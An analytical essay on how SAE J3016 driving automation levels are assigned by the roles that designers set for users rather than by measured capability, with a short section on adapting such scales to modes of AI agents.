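# Roles Rather Than Capability: How SAE Driving Levels Are Assigned and What an Agent Scale Could Take from Them

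## Driving automation levels and the terms they use

The SAE levels of driving automation are a scale, numbered 0 to 5, for features that do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. They come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. Each level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can have features at several levels.

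A car might have two driving automation features at different levels. Adaptive cruise control, at Level 1, holds a gap to the vehicle in front. The other feature, at Level 4, drives the whole car on freeways without help from anyone. On the way to the freeway, the person behind the wheel turns on the cruise control. She is still the driver because she steers, watches the traffic and brakes when the gap closes too much in a curve. On the freeway she switches to the Level 4 feature and becomes a passenger, although she stays in the driver's seat. Shortly before her exit she takes the wheel and is the driver again. The car is the same throughout, and the two features may share much of their hardware and software. The level describes how the person and the feature divide the work of driving, rather than what the car can do.

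SAE International's driving automation levels describe roles. A role is the part assigned by design to a person or a system, whether or not they perform it well. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Role is separate from capability, which is what a system can do and how reliably. The separation is not complete, because it makes little sense to give a machine the job of stopping safely after a failure if it cannot do so. SAE International therefore treats the table entries that define each level as minimum capabilities.

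SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. The current text, from April 2021, was written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent version as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. The British standards body, BSI (2021), lists the joint text as current and under review, and its German counterpart, DIN, records a revision project that began in August 2023. J3016 is voluntary and does not specify how well a system must drive. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told editors at SAE International in 2021 that the scale is a convention and "could be other than it is", though she defended it as comprehensive and coherent.

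### The dynamic driving task

J3016 rests on a definition of driving that is narrower than the everyday one. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It leaves out strategic decisions: whether to travel, when, where to and by way of which places. Someone who gives a driverless taxi an address has made a strategic decision and has done no driving. SAE International divides the task into six subtasks, which a short stretch of city street can illustrate:

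1. Steering, or lateral vehicle motion control: keeping the car between the lines through a bend.
2. Accelerating and slowing down, or longitudinal vehicle motion control: easing off to keep a gap behind a truck.
3. Monitoring the driving environment: noticing a shape at the curb, recognizing a cyclist and getting ready for her to pull out.
4. Responding to objects and events: braking when the cyclist does pull out.
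5. Planning maneuvers: deciding to overtake a bus, or to change lanes ahead of a turn.
6. Making the car conspicuous: using the turn signals, the headlights, the horn or a wave of the hand.

Object and event detection and response is the term for monitoring and responding together, and the most important boundary on the scale depends on how much of this task the feature performs. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognize or respond to some events, so the person has to catch those. Wendling gave the example of Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 feature from General Motors. She told SAE International that a person using it is still driving, because another car may cut in or something may fall off the truck ahead, and the feature does not guarantee a warning. Her committee also worked on a chart of the levels for the public, but found no correct way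 to draw object and event detection and response. This is unfortunate, because a Level 2 user needs to understand that part of the task to know that she is still driving.

### Fallback, minimal risk condition and operational design domain

Fallback is the response when the automation fails or leaves its conditions of use. Either the user takes over the driving, or the user or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

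Two examples from SAE International show that fallback can happen with or without a minimal risk condition. In the first, a Level 3 feature driving in a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle. It issues a request to intervene, which is an alert for the user to perform the fallback promptly, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds while she gets ready. She takes the wheel and steers around the crash. The car never had to stop, so there was fallback without a minimal risk condition. In the second, a Level 4 vehicle suffers a failure in a city center. It turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The system performed the fallback, and being parked on the shoulder is the minimal risk condition. With a worse failure, or in a worse place, the vehicle might only be able to stop in its own lane.

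Driving and fallback are separate functions, and a system that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback. Some Level 3 features can pull onto an empty shoulder by themselves, but they may have nowhere to go on a bridge without one, to use Wendling's example. These features stay at Level 3 because the user must be ready to take over in such cases.

A Level 4 feature may also alert the person in the driver's seat, for instance when the freeway is about to end, and this alert is easy to confuse with the one at Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on J3016, explains that the person must drive when prompted at Level 3 in order to maintain safety, but at Level 4 only in order to reach her destination. If she has fallen asleep, the Level 4 system brings the car to a minimal risk condition without completing the trip.

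The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a feature is designed to work. It can cover types of road, places, weather, light, speed and traffic. One example in J3016 is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them along prescribed roads to a distribution center 30 miles away, in daytime only. A feature has a single domain, which can combine many conditions, and it works as designed only when all of them hold. The edge of a domain is not always sharp. A Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines can cross a short stretch where they have faded by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it issues a request to intervene.

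"Level 4" by itself could therefore mean a feature that parks a car in a garage or one that drives across a city. SAE International asks for both the level and the domain so that the description is accurate. Levels 0 and 5 are the only exceptions. A Level 5 feature can operate wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive a conventional vehicle. This excludes flooded roads and white-out snowstorms.

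### The six levels

The table uses "system" for the driving automation while it is switched on.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who detects and responds | Who handles fallback | Operational design domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
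| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Features at Levels 1 and 2 support a driver. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task while it is on, and J3016 reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent for the feature.

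Across the six levels, the person in the driver's seat has only three jobs: driver at Levels 0, 1 and 2, fallback-ready user at Level 3, and passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The step from Level 1 to 2 shifts some work to the machine, but the driver must still watch the road. The step from Level 4 to 5 changes nobody's job and only lifts the limits on where and when the feature works. At least this step therefore looks much like a step in capability, even though the scale is based on roles. SAE International regards the division of work and the conditions of use as independent, and says it combined them into one set of numbers for simplicity.

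### User roles

J3016 names five roles for the people involved. The roles do not overlap, but one person can hold several of them at different times in a single trip.

A driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task or the fallback in real time, but need not be at the wheel. For example, a driver might stand beside the car and hold down a button on the key fob while a Level 2 feature parks it. If a dog runs into the car's path, she lets go and the car stops. She is a remote driver because she is doing the detecting and responding.

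A fallback-ready user is responsible for fallback while a Level 3 feature is on. She doesn't have to supervise the feature, but she must be qualified and able to drive, and she must respond to a request to intervene or to an evident failure such as a tire blowout. A passenger has no role in operating the vehicle, wherever she sits.

The other two roles belong to driverless operation. A driverless operation dispatcher puts a vehicle in service by verifying that it is ready and engaging the system. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The system still performs the whole driving task, so the assistant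 is not driving.

A vehicle's level can depend on whether a remote person drives it or only assists it. Wendling described to SAE International a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The vehicle signals a person in an operations center. If that person steers it past with a joystick, she is driving remotely and the vehicle is Level 3. If she sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass on its own, she is assisting and the vehicle is Level 4. The street and the obstacle are the same in both cases, but the level changes with the person's role. The vehicle's capability may also matter, because the vehicle does more in the second case.

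Driverless vehicles can still have people on shift to assist them remotely, and this remote assistance is now established enough to have its own training guidance. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program under an affiliate of SAE International, published a best practice for companies that run Level 4 and 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026). It covers how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, when to retrain them, and how interface design and the assistants' well-being affect the work.

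### AI agents and agent modes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The same agent can leave very different amounts of work to its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same across versions of the example. In one version, she plans and directs the research herself, while the agent suggests search queries and summarizes reports when she asks. In another, the agent draws up the plan, carries it out and consults her about which literature to explore further. Each version uses a different agent mode, a setting that fixes what the agent may do and what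 its user must do. An agent mode corresponds to a driving feature, and one agent product can have several modes, just as one car can have several features.

Agent designers borrow from J3016 partly because of its standing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organization's in-house agents by risk, cites the SAE levels to show that such a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. Another reason is that agent developers, like carmakers, have to tell people how much of the work and supervision they must still do themselves. The borrowed scales include even systems with very little autonomy. The one in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) includes a grammar checker that suggests corrections but changes nothing unless the user approves, and it ends at full autonomy in all conditions, much as J3016 ends at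 Level 5.

Most of these schemes grade "autonomy", a word that SAE International deliberately avoids. SAE objects that the word leaves unclear whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside parties, and that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and do not govern themselves. Schemes adapted from SAE's levels also do not always keep its emphasis on roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's taxonomy to agents in 2025, but it classes their levels as a measure of the agent's task performance. It classes the levels of Feng and colleagues by the role of the user.

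## What decides a feature's level

How a feature gets its level determines whether the SAE scale measures performance or roles. SAE International classifies features by five elements: whether the system controls steering or speed, whether it controls both at once, whether it also detects and responds to objects and events, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether an operational design domain limits it. Some of the answers come from the manufacturer's decision about what the user must do, although all five elements sound like facts about the machine.

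### The questions applied to a highway feature

Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, turned the SAE levels into a series of yes-or-no questions. They worked for a consortium of six carmakers and wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. One of their examples was Toyota's Automated Highway Driving Assistant. It kept a steady distance from the vehicle ahead, using radio data about how the vehicles in front were accelerating and braking, and it adjusted the steering to hold a line within the lane. The questions go in this order:

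1. Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis, in response to outside objects and events, in place of the driver? If not, it is Level 0. Toyota's feature does.
2. Does it control both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1. Toyota's feature does. (Lane centering and adaptive cruise control can each be Level 1, and together they amount to Level 2 when the driver turns on both.)
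3. Must the driver supervise it during normal operation? If so, it is Level 2. Toyota's view was that she must, so the classification stops here.
4. If nobody has to supervise, does the feature rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3. Toyota's feature would have been Level 3 if the company had let the driver look away but still needed her to take over after a failure.
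5. If it relies on nobody, does it work only in limited conditions? If so, it is Level 4, and otherwise Level 5. A version of Toyota's feature that handled its own fallback would be Level 4, because it would work only on highways.

The feature's level depended on whether the driver had to supervise it, and Tellis and colleagues answered that question by going by what Toyota thought at the time, not by examining the car. They noted that their description of the feature was incomplete, and wrote that classifying any feature correctly requires the manufacturer's description of its proper use. An engineer riding in the car could probably work out that it was controlling both steering and speed, but not whether Toyota expected her to watch the road. SAE International says that the information needed to answer the questions in its own, similar flow diagram "cannot be empirically derived", and it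 makes no exception for the questions about steering and speed.

The two versions differ slightly in wording. SAE International asks whether the system performs the detection and response, while Tellis and colleagues ask whether the driver must supervise. Usually this makes no difference, because the driver does whatever part of the driving task the system does not. But the answer is less clear if a system can detect and respond to everything on its route and the manufacturer still tells the driver to watch.

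### Expected and actual roles

A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. SAE International applies the same rule to a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a Level 3 feature is on. It calls sleeping there improper, and she can no longer respond to a request to intervene, but she is still the fallback-ready user and the feature is still Level 3.

Calling a sleeping person a fallback-ready user does not fit easily with SAE International's own definition, since she is neither able to drive nor receptive to requests to intervene. Taken literally, the definition would mean that she loses the role when she falls asleep, leaving the car with no fallback-ready user. J3016 rules this out, because a role does not depend on what the person actually does. SAE International adds that the system's design and the instructions to the user together determine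 the roles, regardless of malfunctions or mistakes. The definition is therefore best read as a description of the user's job, which she still has while asleep, just as a lifeguard looking at her phone is still the lifeguard.

The rule is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a Level 3 traffic-jam feature leaves its operational design domain because the traffic clears, and the user is asleep. The feature issues a request to intervene and gets no response. The vehicle may then stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle rather than of the automated driving system. The feature is still Level 3, even though the car stopped without human help, because its design relied on the user to respond. The design also sets the user's role, so she had a duty to respond even though she was asleep.

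The user's expected role also has limits. In another of SAE International's examples, the glass falls out of the left side mirror while a Level 3 feature drives along a free-flowing highway. Even a fully receptive user may not notice, and nobody expects her to, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the system drives.

Some cars monitor their users, for instance to check whether a driver is watching the road. SAE International describes this as assessing how far the user is performing her specified role, and considers it useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. But J3016 contains no data on how often users fail to fully perform that role. A reader can work out from it what a sleeping user's role is, but not whether people can stay ready for long periods with nothing to do.

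### Design intent and test vehicles

SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer usually draws on what it learned from designing, developing and testing the feature, and it also defines the feature's proper use. But SAE International holds that no test or set of tests can conclusively identify or verify an automated driving feature's level.

SAE J3016 says that, as a practical matter, no set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level, and it gives little argument for this. Part of the difficulty is surely the number of situations on the road, since a car that copes with ten thousand cut-ins may mishandle the next one. But even unlimited testing would show only what the car does when, for example, a truck drops its load. Whether the user should have been watching the truck depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature for and what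 it told the user.

Poor performance does not automatically change a feature's level. If a feature designed for Level 5 meets a road that it cannot drive, SAE International does not demote it to Level 4 for that alone. A manufacturer's label can still be wrong, however. SAE International accepts that someone might properly say that a feature fails the definition of Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. The feature is then Level 3, but this does not show that it is unsafe. So an outsider who cannot measure a level can still dispute one by pointing to work that the manufacturer has left to people.

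A feature's level follows its intended production design, even during testing and whether the vehicle is a prototype or already on sale. Suppose a company is developing a Level 4 robotaxi and puts a test driver behind the wheel. She watches the road and brakes when the software makes a mistake, just as the driver of a Level 2 feature does. The feature is still Level 4 during these tests, and SAE International considers it incorrect to call it Level 2.

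A test driver is an awkward case for a scale based on expected roles. The company told her to supervise, so supervising is her expected role as well as her actual one, but the level describes the role of a future customer. The rule makes sense because without it, every feature tested this way would start at Level 2 and change level on the day the company removed the test driver, even if the design stayed the same. The drawback is that knowing a feature is Level 4 isn't enough to work out who is watching the road. One also has to know whether the car is being tested.

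### Capability as a minimum condition

Capability is still relevant to a feature's level in J3016. SAE International defines an automated driving system by what its hardware and software are capable of doing, and describes the ability to perform the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition as the primary difference between Levels 4 and 3. It also reasons that changes in what a system does change the user's role, which is why those changes can serve as a basis for sorting features.

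Editors at SAE International's magazines have also described J3016 in terms of capability. *ISO collaboration to update SAE Recommended Practice regarding driving automation* (2021), SAE Update's announcement of the 2021 text, called it the industry's "most-cited reference for driving automation capabilities". *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), an interview with Wendling in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, described the levels as a "perpetually controversial" classification for automated-driving capability. The document's history may partly explain why it is described in terms of both capability and roles. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) reports that J3016 first gave engineers a common technical terminology and expanded over time to recognize the human roles.

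Capability matters because each role requires a minimum of it. SAE International illustrates this with a faulty brake caliper that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. A driver using a Level 2 feature sees the car drifting and corrects it or switches the feature off. A Level 4 system has to detect the drift itself, correct it and continue in a reduced mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. At a minimum, a Level 3 system must detect that it is about to leave its operational design domain, request help in time, and prevent anyone from using it outside that domain. Features at Levels 1 and 2 do not have to enforce their limits, because a driver judges when to use them.

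Ability beyond a level's minimum does not raise a feature's level, so a Level 3 feature that can pull onto an empty shoulder stays at Level 3. The manufacturer also cannot call it a partial Level 4, because the levels are categories and SAE International does not allow fractions of them. A feature's abilities limit which levels the manufacturer can truthfully assign, and within those limits, the division of work between user and system determines the level.

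This account works for most of the scale, but there is one exception at the top. In an example from SAE International, a system can drive on all roads in the United States but may not cross into Canada or Mexico, because the law there forbids it or the company sees no business case. The system still counts as Level 5 because the restriction does not come from a limit in its technology. The people inside would be passengers at Level 4 too, so capability directly decides the level here.

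The other difficulty is at Level 2, where the driver supervises because, according to a note to the definition, the feature is capable of only limited detection and response. This sounds like a maximum for capability, even though the table entries are supposed to be minimums. A feature that could handle every event in its domain would seem too capable for Level 2.

### The same software with different user duties

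A hypothetical company has written software that steers and controls speed on divided highways in dry daylight. The software has responded correctly to everything in the company's tests, and it gives a warning ten seconds before it leaves its operational design domain. It can pull over by itself only where there is an emergency lane. The company releases identical code in two products with different instructions.

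| | Supervised product | Unsupervised product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the user | Watch the road and correct any error, with or without a warning | Read if you like, but take over when you hear the warning |
| A ladder falls from a truck and the software does not react | The user should notice and brake | The software should have reacted |
| The highway is about to end | The user should see this coming and take over | The software should warn the user, who then takes over |
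| Level | 2 | 3 |

The two cars behave identically when the ladder falls. In the supervised product, catching the miss is part of the work the company left to the driver. SAE International does not count a momentary lapse by a Level 2 feature as a system failure if the lapse comes from an inherent design limit. In the unsupervised product, the software has failed at work the company gave to it.

Suppose the company prints a third manual that allows the user to sleep, and calls the result Level 4. The label would be false until the company improved the software, which cannot reach a minimal risk condition where there is no emergency lane. The Level 3 product also depends on the software being good enough. One missed ladder does not change its level, but if the software regularly missed such objects, the company would have had no good grounds for letting users look away.

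It is less clear whether the supervised product is really Level 2. If limited detection is part of the definition of Level 2, the company has mislabeled a Level 3 feature. But the note may only explain why Level 2 drivers normally have to supervise, in which case the label is correct. The second reading fits the rest of J3016 better, because instructions help determine roles and SAE International says one system can deliver features at several levels using "much of the same" hardware and software. But that phrase does not cover features whose hardware and software are identical, so the question remains open. The company could also say it has not yet shown its detection to be complete, which would be hard to disprove.

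A manufacturer may have commercial reasons to choose the lower level. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes carmakers' preference for advanced Level 2 features partly to high costs, weak demand and the manufacturer's liability at Level 3.

### The objection to self-reported levels

The obvious objection to using design intent is that the manufacturer has an interest in which level is assigned. Tellis and colleagues acknowledge that classification depends on self-reporting. A company might call a feature Level 2 to keep the user responsible for watching the road. Another might call a weak prototype Level 4 because it hopes to build a Level 4 feature. Track tests alone would not prove either company wrong.

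The best reply is that people need to know the level before anyone can measure it. Tellis and colleagues want engineers to be able to work out the relevant requirements and test procedures when they propose a design, not only after they have developed it. Users need to know the level in advance too. If it dropped from 3 to 2 whenever the software missed something, a user would learn only after the miss that she should have been watching. This reply seems right, although the engineering argument comes from an interested party, since the consortium consisted of carmakers and Wendling co-wrote the report.

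Regulators can also check performance separately from the level. China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The checks include an assessment of the manufacturer, a review of its safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) and confirmatory tests. A company that claims Level 3 for poor software could fail these checks.

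Such checks are less useful when a company claims too low a level, because the level it chooses affects which checks apply. Tellis and colleagues would test Level 1 and 2 features mainly on whether the driver can take over at any time, and higher levels on how well the system itself drives within its domain. The Chinese standard does not cover Level 2. In the invented example, the unsupervised product would have to meet that standard, but the supervised product would not, even though both run the same code. To catch a level that is too low, a regulator would probably have to examine the owner's manual, the marketing and the company's internal design documents as well as the car. The text of J3016 does not show whether companies often understate levels for this reason.

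## Why features get levels and emergency braking does not

SAE levels describe a person's job while a feature is on. A manufacturer can assign a level to adaptive cruise control because it takes over part of the driver's work, even though it mainly makes driving more convenient. Automatic emergency braking may save the driver's life, but it gets no level because it acts only for a moment when a crash is close and leaves all of the work with the driver.

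### One trip with four features

The levels apply to features, and one driving automation system can have features at several levels. SAE International gives the example of a system that offers Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking.

| Part of the trip | Feature in use | Level | Her role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential streets | None | 0 | Driver, who does everything |
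| Open main road | Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Driver, who steers, watches the road and supervises the feature |
| Freeway in light traffic | Highway assistance | 2 | Driver, who watches the road and supervises the feature |
| Freeway in a traffic jam | Traffic-jam feature | 3 | Fallback-ready user, who may look away but must respond to a request to intervene |
| Freeway after the jam clears | None | 0 | Driver |
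| Entrance to the parking garage | Valet parking | 4 | Driverless operation dispatcher, who gets out and sends the car to find a space |

The level changes five times on this trip, but her role changes only three times. She is still the driver when she turns on cruise control and then highway assistance, although her hands and feet have less to do. Her role changes in the traffic jam because she can stop watching the road. It changes back when the traffic clears, because the Level 3 feature works only in dense traffic. It changes a third time at the garage, where she would be a passenger if she stayed in the car, but she sends it off empty.

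A single level for the whole car would mislead a driver for most of a trip. If the dealer called the car Level 4 because of its valet parking, she might think she could sleep on the freeway.

SAE International says that the feature or features in use determine the level at any given moment. Two Level 1 features can therefore amount to Level 2 when the driver uses them together.

This is a lot for ordinary drivers to keep track of. Streetsblog's opinion piece *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) called J3016 too confusing for educating consumers. It argued that even a team from J.D. Power, the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium and a consumer-education group got the main question of a survey wrong. The objection has some merit, because SAE International wants the levels to clarify the driver's role and to be useful in the media and public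 discourse. But giving each car a single level would be simpler only because it would leave out what the driver needs to know. A display telling her whether she has to watch the road right now would probably help her more than any level number.

### Driverless vehicles and the phrase "autonomous vehicle"

For one kind of vehicle, the feature's level and the vehicle's level are effectively the same. SAE International calls it an ADS-dedicated vehicle, where ADS stands for automated driving system. In normal operation, the system drives it on every trip. An example is a campus shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, whose passengers have no other feature to switch to. A person may still drive an ADS-dedicated vehicle occasionally, for instance to move it around a depot after a repair.

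A car with Level 4 valet parking is a "conventional vehicle", because someone has to drive it for part of every trip. SAE International admits that this name may be counterintuitive. A dual-mode vehicle can make a complete trip with or without a driver.

The absence of a driver doesn't determine the level, even for an ADS-dedicated vehicle. A shuttle that can drive only on one campus has a limited operational design domain, so it isn't Level 5, and it might be Level 3 rather than Level 4. Earlier editions of J3016 restricted ADS-dedicated vehicles to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows Level 3 if a remote fallback-ready user can notice requests to intervene and evident failures, and then drive the vehicle over a wireless link.

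SAE International advises against the phrases "automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle", partly because the driving is automated, not the vehicle. A listener cannot tell from either phrase whether a person ever drives the vehicle. Tellis and colleagues add that a car with driving automation often runs with it switched off, and that even a Level 5 system does not automate parts of the car unrelated to driving.

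SAE International instead recommends "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" for a car that has a Level 3 feature and "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle" for a car that is using one. These terms are clumsy, but a listener can tell from the second that the car currently needs a fallback-ready user.

### What "sustained" means

A function gets a level from 1 to 5 only if it performs part or all of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. SAE International defines "sustained" as performance "both between and across external events". An external event is a situation on the road that calls for a response, such as another vehicle, a lane marking or a traffic sign. So a function has to respond to these events and keep working between them.

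Adaptive cruise control does both. In an example from Tellis and colleagues, the car comes up behind a slower vehicle and the feature adjusts its speed. When the slower vehicle leaves the lane, the feature returns to the speed that the driver set. It has controlled the speed before, during and after the event. Here is how six common functions compare:

| Function | Does it respond to external events? | Does it keep working between them? | Level from 1 to 5 |
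| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | Yes, it brakes when a collision is close | No | None |
| Electronic stability control | It acts briefly when the car is losing stability | No | None |
| Lane keeping assistance | Yes, it corrects the steering when the car strays | No | None |
| Lane centering | Yes, it follows the lane | Yes | 1 |
| Conventional cruise control | No | Yes, it holds a set speed | None |
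| Adaptive cruise control | Yes, it adjusts to the vehicle ahead | Yes | 1 |

Lane keeping assistance and lane centering are easy to confuse because both steer the car in response to lane markings. On a gentle bend, a driver with lane keeping assistance has to steer. If she does not, the car drifts toward the line and the system nudges it back. Lane centering steers through the whole bend while she supervises.

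This difference matters most when the driver is also using adaptive cruise control. With lane centering, the car steers and controls its speed, and her main job is to supervise. Tellis and colleagues warn that this role may be less natural for drivers and may make them complacent. With lane keeping assistance, she still has to steer, and the driving is still Level 1. Tellis and colleagues therefore consider it useful to separate functions that can combine into Level 2 from those that cannot. If both lane functions were Level 1, their levels would not show which one could turn the driver into a supervisor.

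The exclusion of conventional cruise control is less convincing. It can run for an hour, and Tellis and colleagues describe it as "sustained closed-loop control" of speed, using "sustained" in roughly its ordinary sense. It gets no level because it does not react to anything on the road, and would hold 65 miles per hour even if the car were about to hit a stopped truck. They conclude that it does not alter the driver's role. It does change the driver's work a little, by removing the need to press the accelerator to climb a hill. But the driver must still respond to all traffic, so this is a reasonable place to draw the line, though not the only possible one.

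The documents are inconsistent about whether the excluded functions have no level or are Level 0. SAE International puts emergency braking outside the scope of J3016, but also says it is not classifiable "other than at Level 0". SAE International's *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (2023) describes warnings and momentary interventions as Level 0, as do Tellis and colleagues.

These statements are easiest to reconcile if we treat Level 0 as a description of the driving. At Level 0 the driver performs the whole driving task, whether or not emergency braking is available. The braking function cannot be a Level 0 feature, because J3016 defines features as belonging to Levels 1 to 5. If emergency braking is available while a Level 2 feature is on, the driving is Level 2.

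### Three principles of operation

Warnings and momentary interventions still need a place in any full account of what a car does. Shi, Gasser and colleagues (2020), in *The Principles of Operation Framework*, proposed sorting functions by how they operate before giving them levels. Most of the team worked at the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), whose own levels were the basis for SAE's. They distinguished three principles:

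- **Principle A, information and warning.** These functions affect the car's movement only if the driver acts on them. Examples are a display of oil pressure, a drowsiness alert and a lane departure warning.
- **Principle B, sustained automation.** These functions perform part or all of the driving task continuously. They are the features at SAE Levels 1 to 5.
- **Principle C, momentary intervention.** These functions act on the car briefly in a dangerous situation, as automatic emergency braking does.

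One car can have functions of all three kinds, and one function can use more than one principle. For example, a crash avoidance function that sounds an alarm as it brakes uses both A and C. Common labels often don't distinguish between the principles. SAE International avoids the term "advanced driver assistance systems" because people use it for collision warnings and emergency braking as well as for adaptive cruise control.

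Shi and colleagues also proposed separate levels for Principle C. An earlier version of the scheme, by Gasser, Frey and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, sets these out in detail. They depend on how much control the function takes and how close the danger is:

| Level | The driver is not acting as expected, but no crash is imminent | A crash is imminent |
| --- | --- | --- |
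| Alpha: supports the driver's own action | Corrects the steering when the car is leaving its lane | Adds brake pressure after the driver starts to brake |
| Beta: acts in the driver's place | Controls steering and speed to a limited extent, to reduce the risk quickly when a driver is incapacitated | Brakes automatically, after which the driver must take over at once |
| Gamma: takes complete control | Drives until the car reaches a minimal risk condition | Resolves the danger and manages the return of control to the driver |

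Even this table excludes electronic stability control. Gasser and colleagues limit their scheme to functions that guide a car through traffic using sensors that perceive its surroundings. Stability control helps keep the car stable, and it detects the state of the road only indirectly, from wheel speed and the car's rotation.

The 2021 edition of J3016 describes the three principles and places the SAE levels under Principle B. It does not use the alpha, beta and gamma levels.

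### Safety benefits and the driver's job

Gasser and colleagues object that the SAE levels leave emergency braking invisible, which "cannot satisfy" given its effect on traffic safety. But they agree with SAE International that it should not have an SAE level. They report that people have tried to classify such functions, usually as Level 1, and reject this as inconsistent because the functions do not operate continuously.

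Gasser and colleagues call momentary interventions highly beneficial for traffic safety, but give no crash figures. If emergency braking prevented ten times as many injuries as lane centering, that would be an excellent reason to put it in every car, but it would not change what the driver has to do. Two drivers approaching a line of stopped cars both have to see it and brake, even if only one of them has emergency braking. If the driver who has it is looking at her phone, her car may stop in time, but she has still neglected her job. Calling the function Level 1 would wrongly suggest that she could leave some of the braking to it. Similarly, an automatic block on deleting files might mislead the user of an AI agent into thinking she no longer had to check the agent's work.

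The levels have never measured safety benefits. SAE International describes active safety systems, such as emergency braking, as designed mainly for safety rather than comfort or convenience. Tellis and colleagues expected the first automated driving features to focus on convenience, with indirect safety benefits that might be demonstrated later. A car buyer who looked only at the levels could therefore miss some of the most useful safety equipment.

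Car buyers can find out about emergency braking in other ways. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2015) is the US road safety regulator's final decision on a plan to recommend car models with emergency braking that meets its performance criteria. The recommendation depends on how well the braking works, and the function doesn't need a driving automation level to qualify.

The wording of J3016 may once have suggested that systems such as emergency braking were excluded from the levels because they were less valuable. SAE International wrote in the 2016 edition that these systems "merely" provide momentary intervention. The 2021 edition omits that word, and the argument for the exclusion is just as strong without it.

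Emergency braking counts as driving automation when the car has no driver. If a child runs into the road in front of a robotaxi, the automated driving system brakes hard as part of driving, and SAE International does not treat this as a separate emergency braking feature. An ordinary car might brake just as hard, but it would do so because the driver, who was responsible for braking, had not.

### Cases near the boundary

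A function can get a level even if it runs only briefly. In an example from Tellis and colleagues, a car finds a parking space and steers itself in while the driver works the pedals and looks out for obstacles. The maneuver may take less than a minute, but SAE International classifies such a feature as Level 1. The driver knows before the maneuver starts that she is handing over the steering for all of it, whereas she never hands over any part of the driving to emergency braking.

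A correction can also last a long time without getting a level. Gasser and colleagues include a function that slows the car to the speed limit whenever the driver exceeds it. With an impatient driver on an empty road, it might be active for miles. They still classify it as a temporary intervention. This seems right, because the driver remains responsible for choosing a safe speed and for slowing down in traffic.

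Functions that take over from a driver who has stopped responding are harder to classify. Some cars with Level 2 features brake to a full stop if the driver no longer shows that she is supervising. SAE International says this resembles the "failure mitigation strategy" of a car with a Level 3 feature, but reserves that term for features that need no supervision. The feature remains Level 2 because the driver was supposed to be supervising throughout.

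The gamma level goes further, with functions that could take complete control if a driver collapsed and drive until they reached a minimal risk condition. Gasser and colleagues write that this differs from Level 4 or 5 only in its objective, which includes positive knowledge that the driver is unavailable. Such a function would respond to other vehicles and keep driving between events, so it seems to meet SAE International's definition of "sustained" and can't be excluded by that definition alone.

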